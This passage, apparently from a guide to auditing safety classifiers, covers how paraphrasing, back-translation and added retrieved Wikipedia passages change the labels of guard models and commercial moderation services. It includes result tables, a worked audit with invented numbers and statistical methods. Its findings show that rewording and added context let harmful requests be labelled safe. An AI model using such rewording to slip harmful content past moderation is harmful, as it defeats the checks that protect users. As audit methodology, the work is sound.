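3. Adjust a small number of added weights to reduce the average distance from the target, (1/n) Σ |pᵢ − p̂|.

Suppose a classifier gives five paraphrases safety scores of 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.95. Their mean is 0.52, so training towards the mean would teach the model to call them all safe. Pinneri and Louizos instead choose the target based on the skew of the scores on the log-odds scale. If a few paraphrases look much safer than the rest, as here, they use the 25th percentile, which is 0.35, or "unsafe". If a few look much less safe, they use the 75th percentile, and if the scores are roughly symmetric, the 40th. Training towards the mean often gave the fewest label flips, but it pushed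 scores towards "safe" and slightly lowered accuracy.

The table shows results for the skew-based target. The flip columns give the share of originals with at least one flipped paraphrase, not the flip rate per pair. The accuracy figures come from BeaverTails, a benchmark with human safety labels.

| Model | Flips, originals labelled unsafe: before → after | Flips, originals labelled safe: before → after | Accuracy: before → after |
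|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 79.5% → 36.8% | 1.3% → 2.9% | 68.7% → 72.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 59.1% → 50.0% | 0.5% → 1.6% | 72.5% → 74.5% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 67.4% → 46.8% | 4.3% → 3.6% | 79.9% → 79.8% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 79.7% → 65.4% | 1.5% → 2.3% | 80.8% → 82.9% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 63.6% → 33.8% | 0.8% → 3.6% | 48.0% → 49.1% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 59.4% → 35.7% | 1.1% → 1.8% | 47.7% → 49.1% |

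Training reduced flips from "unsafe" in every model but increased flips from "safe" in five of the six. If 95% of originals were labelled safe both before and after training, the overall share of originals with a flip would have risen from 3.5% to 4.0% for Llama Guard 3 8B. The groups of unsafe originals may also have been small, since the unrounded figure for that model, 59.09%, matches 13 out of 22. Some flips from "unsafe" were probably correct responses to softened paraphrases.

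Accuracy rose by 1.6 percentage points on average; the paper's figure of about 2.5% is relative to the starting accuracy. ShieldGemma's accuracy stayed below 50% on a two-label task, so its low flip rate on safe originals is not evidence that it classifies well.

The paper's headline result is a fall of about 58% in variability across paraphrases. That figure matches the average fall in a different measure, which groups the original texts into three bands by safety score, finds the share of texts with a label flip in each band, and averages the three shares equally. This measure can improve even when no labels change. Temperature scaling divides every log odds by the same number, so it can't move a score across 0.5, but it cut the three-band average for ShieldGemma 2B from 35% to 1% by moving texts between bands. An audit should count flips at the cut-off the platform uses.

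One of the paper's examples also shows the risk of training on doubtful paraphrases. Llama Guard 3 8B originally scored "Don't let anyone in" at 0.21 and "Prevent any unauthorized access" at 0.90. After training, the scores were 0.12 and 0.44, so both sentences counted as unsafe. But the second sentence is an ordinary security instruction, and it doesn't exclude authorised people.

### Closed services and added documents

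Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, audited four commercial moderation services. They reworded online comments either by translating one sentence into German and back or by asking GPT-3.5-Turbo to rewrite the comment. The table shows how much the share of comments flagged as unsafe changed, in percentage points, across five sets of comments.

| Service | Back-translation | Language-model rewording |
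|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 4.7 to 5.7 | 20.1 to 31.8 |
| Perspective (Google) | 1.3 to 2.6 | 7.3 to 14.4 |
| Google Cloud Natural Language | 2.8 to 6.4 | 8.8 to 17.4 |
| Clarifai | 1.7 to 2.9 | 5.4 to 12.8 |

These are net changes, so the true flip rates are at least this high. Back-translation may appear to have a smaller effect partly because it changed only one sentence of each comment.

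Some of the changed decisions were correct because rewriting had made the comments harmless. Achara and Chhabra checked rewrites of harmful comments by hand and found this in 19 of 200 from one source and 16 of 100 from Reddit. That probably explains only part of the effect, since OpenAI's service stopped flagging 65% of the Reddit comments it had flagged before they were rewritten.

A classifier's label can also change when only the text's context changes. Many chatbots look up documents related to a question and add them to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) added five Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful requests and ran five guard models with and without them. The passages were harmless and the requests were unchanged, so the correct label was still "unsafe".

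The models changed their label on an average of 10.9% of requests, ranging from 3% to 24%. Of these flips, 72% were from right to wrong. When the models judged a chatbot's answers instead, 8.4% of labels flipped, and in a hand-checked sample of 150 flips, 64% were from right to wrong.

On 1,569 safe requests, about 14% of labels flipped, but only a third of those flips were harmful. The researchers suggest that encyclopedic text makes the models more likely to answer "safe", which corrects false alarms on safe requests but hides real problems in harmful ones. This pattern would not have shown up in a test set with only one kind of request.

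A single passage caused most of the effect. Telling the models to ignore the documents reduced flips for three of the five models when they judged requests, but it raised the share of harmful flips for four of them. More reasoning helped the one model tested by only 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points.

Newer models may be more robust to rewording. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, reworded users' English requests in six ways, and no general-purpose model's flip rate rose more than 1.4 percentage points above its own noise. However, the models were judging an AI agent's next action, which stayed the same when the request was reworded.

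### A worked audit with invented numbers

Everything in this example is invented for illustration. A platform wants to test a fine-tuned encoder that labels comments "allowed" or "toxic". The auditors draw 400 comments at random, 200 with each correct label. Each gets one paraphrase and one counterfactual rewrite:

- Original: "Only a fool would write this." (toxic)
- Paraphrase: "Whoever wrote this must be an idiot." (toxic)
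- Counterfactual rewrite: "Only an expert would write this." (allowed)

In moderation, a good counterfactual rewrite keeps the topic and changes whether the text is harmful. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes training pairs that keep the topic and wording and vary only the intent, so that the classifier can't choose the label from a word such as "firearm". The texts need not be offensive. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) pairs a photograph of a railing at a cliff edge with the question "Can I stand behind the railing?" or "Can I stand beyond the railing?"

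The checkers reject 36 paraphrases, 29 of them softened versions of toxic comments, and the writers replace these by hand. Before running the classifier, the auditors agree that a flip rate above 5% would block its release.

| Correct label | Originals right | Harmful flips | Corrective flips | Paraphrases right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic (200) | 170 | 20 | 6 | 156 |
| Allowed (200) | 182 | 8 | 10 | 184 |
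| All (400) | 352 | 28 | 16 | 340 |

There are 44 flips in 400 pairs, a flip rate of 11%. The Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions, is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of pairs and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.11 and n = 400, it runs from 8.3% to 14.4%. The whole interval is above 5%, so the classifier fails.

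The more familiar formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), gives a similar result here but is unreliable for rare events. With no flips in 400 pairs, its interval would be 0% to 0%, whereas Wilson's runs from 0% to about 1%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, 2025) found in simulations with 100 items that the familiar 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson's interval or a Bayesian one.

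Overall accuracy falls from 88% to 85%. The loss is all on toxic comments, where accuracy falls from 85% to 78%. The flip rate is 13% for toxic comments and 9% for allowed ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The overall flip rate depends on the share of comments that are toxic. If one comment in 20 on the platform is toxic, the expected flip rate there is 0.05 × 13% + 0.95 × 9% = 9.2%.

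The classifier labels 304 of the 400 counterfactual rewrites correctly (76%). It gets both texts right in 262 pairs, for a pair accuracy of 65.5% (interval 60.7% to 70.0%). It gets only the original right in 90 pairs, only the rewrite in 42 and neither in 6. In 62 of the 90, the edit made a toxic comment harmless, but the classifier still flagged it. Since the classifier also misses toxic comments when their wording changes, it probably relies too much on particular words.

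The auditors then compare final-layer hidden states. To correct for word overlap, they also make a second version of 100 of the originals by replacing one word with a synonym, such as "Only an idiot would write this". Each synonym swap shares as many words with its original as the counterfactual rewrite does.

| Compared with the original | Average cosine |
|---|---|
| Synonym swap | 0.97 |
| Paraphrase | 0.93 |
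| Counterfactual rewrite | 0.91 |
| Random comment with the same label | 0.88 |
| Random comment with the other label | 0.72 |

The raw similarity margin between paraphrases and rewrites is 0.93 − 0.91 = 0.02. The random-pair baseline is 0.80, the average of the last two rows, so the rescaled margin is 0.02/(1 − 0.80) = 0.10. With word overlap matched, the rescaled margin is (0.97 − 0.91)/0.20 = 0.30, assuming the rewrites of those 100 originals also average 0.91. If the raw difference has a standard deviation of 0.08 across the 100 originals, the 95% interval for the rescaled margin is about 0.22 to 0.38. The hidden states therefore respond to the change of meaning, and the raw margin was small mainly because the paraphrases share few words with the originals.

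With a prompted model, the auditors would also have to measure how often labels change between identical runs. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that a commercial model changed about 3% of its verdicts at least once in five identical runs, always on cases close to its cut-off. Demirkiran and Ernstberger measured noise with repeated runs and with a placebo that changed only the spacing. If 3% of labels flip under the placebo and 11% under paraphrase, the rewording accounts for roughly 8 of the 11 percentage points.

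### Several paraphrases of each text

Suppose the auditors write five paraphrases of each comment and find 220 flips in 2,000 pairs. The flip rate is again 11%, but the pairs are not independent, because a comment close to the classifier's boundary may flip on all five paraphrases while a clear-cut one flips on none. Treating the pairs as independent gives an interval from 9.7% to 12.4%, which is too narrow.

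The remedy is to resample whole comments, a method called the cluster bootstrap:

1. Draw 400 originals at random from the 400, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Take all five paraphrases of each one drawn, and compute the flip rate.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Sort the results and report the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

A formula from survey research predicts how much the clustering matters. The variance grows by a factor of

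1 + ρ(m − 1),

where m is the number of paraphrases per original and ρ is the correlation between flips of the same original. With ρ = 0.4 and m = 5, the factor is 2.6. The 2,000 pairs are then worth about 770 independent ones, and the interval runs from about 8.8% to 13.2%. Extra paraphrases still help, but new originals help more.

The correction for grouped examples can be large. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that grouping questions by passage tripled the standard error on one reading test. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), resampling 200 groups instead of 1,200 pairs widened the intervals by 11% to 27%. *evalci* (2026) presents a Python library for this kind of resampling, and *GYROval* (2026) cites about 50 groups as the usual minimum. If several originals come from one conversation, the auditors should resample conversations.

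Miller recommends comparing two classifiers by calculating the difference between their results on each item. Auditors can also resample these differences by original text, which usually gives a narrower interval than comparing two separate flip rates.

### Reading labels and hidden states together

In the worked example, the auditors decided in advance to call a paraphrase "far" if its cosine similarity to the original was below 0.88, the average for random comments with the same label.

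| Label | Hidden state | Paraphrases | Likely reading | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Near | 290 | The classifier treats the two texts alike, or it responds to little in either | Pair accuracy on the same originals |
| Kept | Far | 66 | The difference doesn't matter to the classification head, or it moved the text away from the boundary | Change in score, then more paraphrases where the score moved towards the boundary |
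| Flipped | Near | 20 | The original was close to the boundary | The original's score, and a repeat run for a prompted model |
| Flipped | Far | 24 | The paraphrase lost or added something, or the classifier depends on wording | Blind relabelling by new people, then a search for the words responsible |

The label flips for 27% of far paraphrases and 6% of near ones. But near paraphrases account for 20 of the 44 flips, so an auditor who inspected only the far ones would miss nearly half.

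Results in the "kept and near" cell can hide a serious fault, even though this cell looks safest. *Consistent but Dangerous* (2026) tested models that answer questions about medical images. For the model with the lowest flip rate, 1.5%, the study classed 98.5% of cases as "dangerous" because the model's answers were stable but did not depend on the image.

A counterfactual rewrite changes the correct label, so a kept label suggests an error. The classifier kept its label on 132 of these rewrites. In 42 of those pairs it had mislabelled the original, so the same label happened to be right for the rewrite. In the other 90, it mislabelled the rewrite. If the hidden state stayed near the original's, the network probably encoded little of the edit. The auditors can compare the distance with that for the synonym swap, then check earlier layers, where the difference may have been larger. If the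 hidden state moved far, the head didn't use the change. Training a new head on the same hidden states would show whether they contain the information needed for the right label.

When the label changes as it should and the hidden state moves far, the classifier has probably responded to the edit, but perhaps only to a single word. A second rewrite that changes the meaning in another way can test this. A correct label change with little movement in the hidden state is also fine if the score ends well past the decision boundary.

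### What the report must state

Another team can repeat the audit only if the report gives these details:

- The exact version of the classifier, the dates of all runs, the cut-off between labels and any limit on text length. In the study of the commercial judge above, the main runs requested the "latest" model and didn't log which version answered.
- For a prompted model, the full prompt, the settings and the moderation policy. As *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) notes, moderation is moving to language models that receive their rules as written text, so a change in the policy can change the labels.
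- How the auditors chose the originals, who or what wrote the rewrites, how people checked them, and how many they discarded for each label.
- All the texts, with the correct and predicted labels. If some are too harmful to publish, the auditors can share them with other researchers on request. Demirkiran and Ernstberger fixed their test files before running any model and published a digital fingerprint of them, so that others can verify that nothing changed afterwards.
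- Counts as well as percentages, with harmful and corrective flips separate, and whether the flip rate is per pair or per original.
- The confidence intervals, the unit of resampling and the flip rate between identical runs.
- For hidden states, the layer, the pooling method, the baselines, the corrections and the cut-off for "far".

The developer has to supply some of the information needed for an audit. *Silent Updates* (2026) includes a checklist for providers that covers whether outsiders can match the deployed model to a published safety evaluation, and whether the provider repeats that evaluation after an update.

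### When only labels are available

Most of the worked audit is possible on a closed service, because flip rate and pair accuracy need only labels. The similarity margin and the four-cell table require the classifier's hidden states, which a closed service does not expose. An open model's hidden states are no substitute, because they describe that model rather than the classifier being audited.

If the service returns only labels, auditors can partly make up for the missing scores by testing several paraphrases of each comment. A comment that the service flags in all five wordings is probably far from the decision boundary, and one that it flags in only three is probably close. If the service does return a score, auditors can track how it changes with the wording, though the score may not be a true probability.

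Auditors can't tell which part of a closed service caused a result. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) points out that such systems may add hidden instructions and filters around the language model. The audit report should therefore attribute its findings to the whole service as it was on the test dates.

Those dates matter because providers change their systems without notice. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found undocumented changes in what commercial models refused or flagged. An earlier paper, *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), describes resubmitting texts to Perspective that it had already scored. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 10,000 prompts in one well-known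 dataset changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. The new scores also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark.

If the classifier is updated in the middle of an audit, the resulting label changes could look like effects of rewording. To avoid this, the auditors should send originals, paraphrases and counterfactual rewrites in mixed order within a short period. They should also send a fixed set of perhaps 50 comments at the start and again at the end. If many more of those labels change than usually change between repeated runs, the classifier has probably been updated and the audit should start again.

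Auditors should save every response, because the service may shut down. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as Perspective's last day. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million texts, which researchers will still be able to study, but nobody will be able to test it on new paraphrases after that date.
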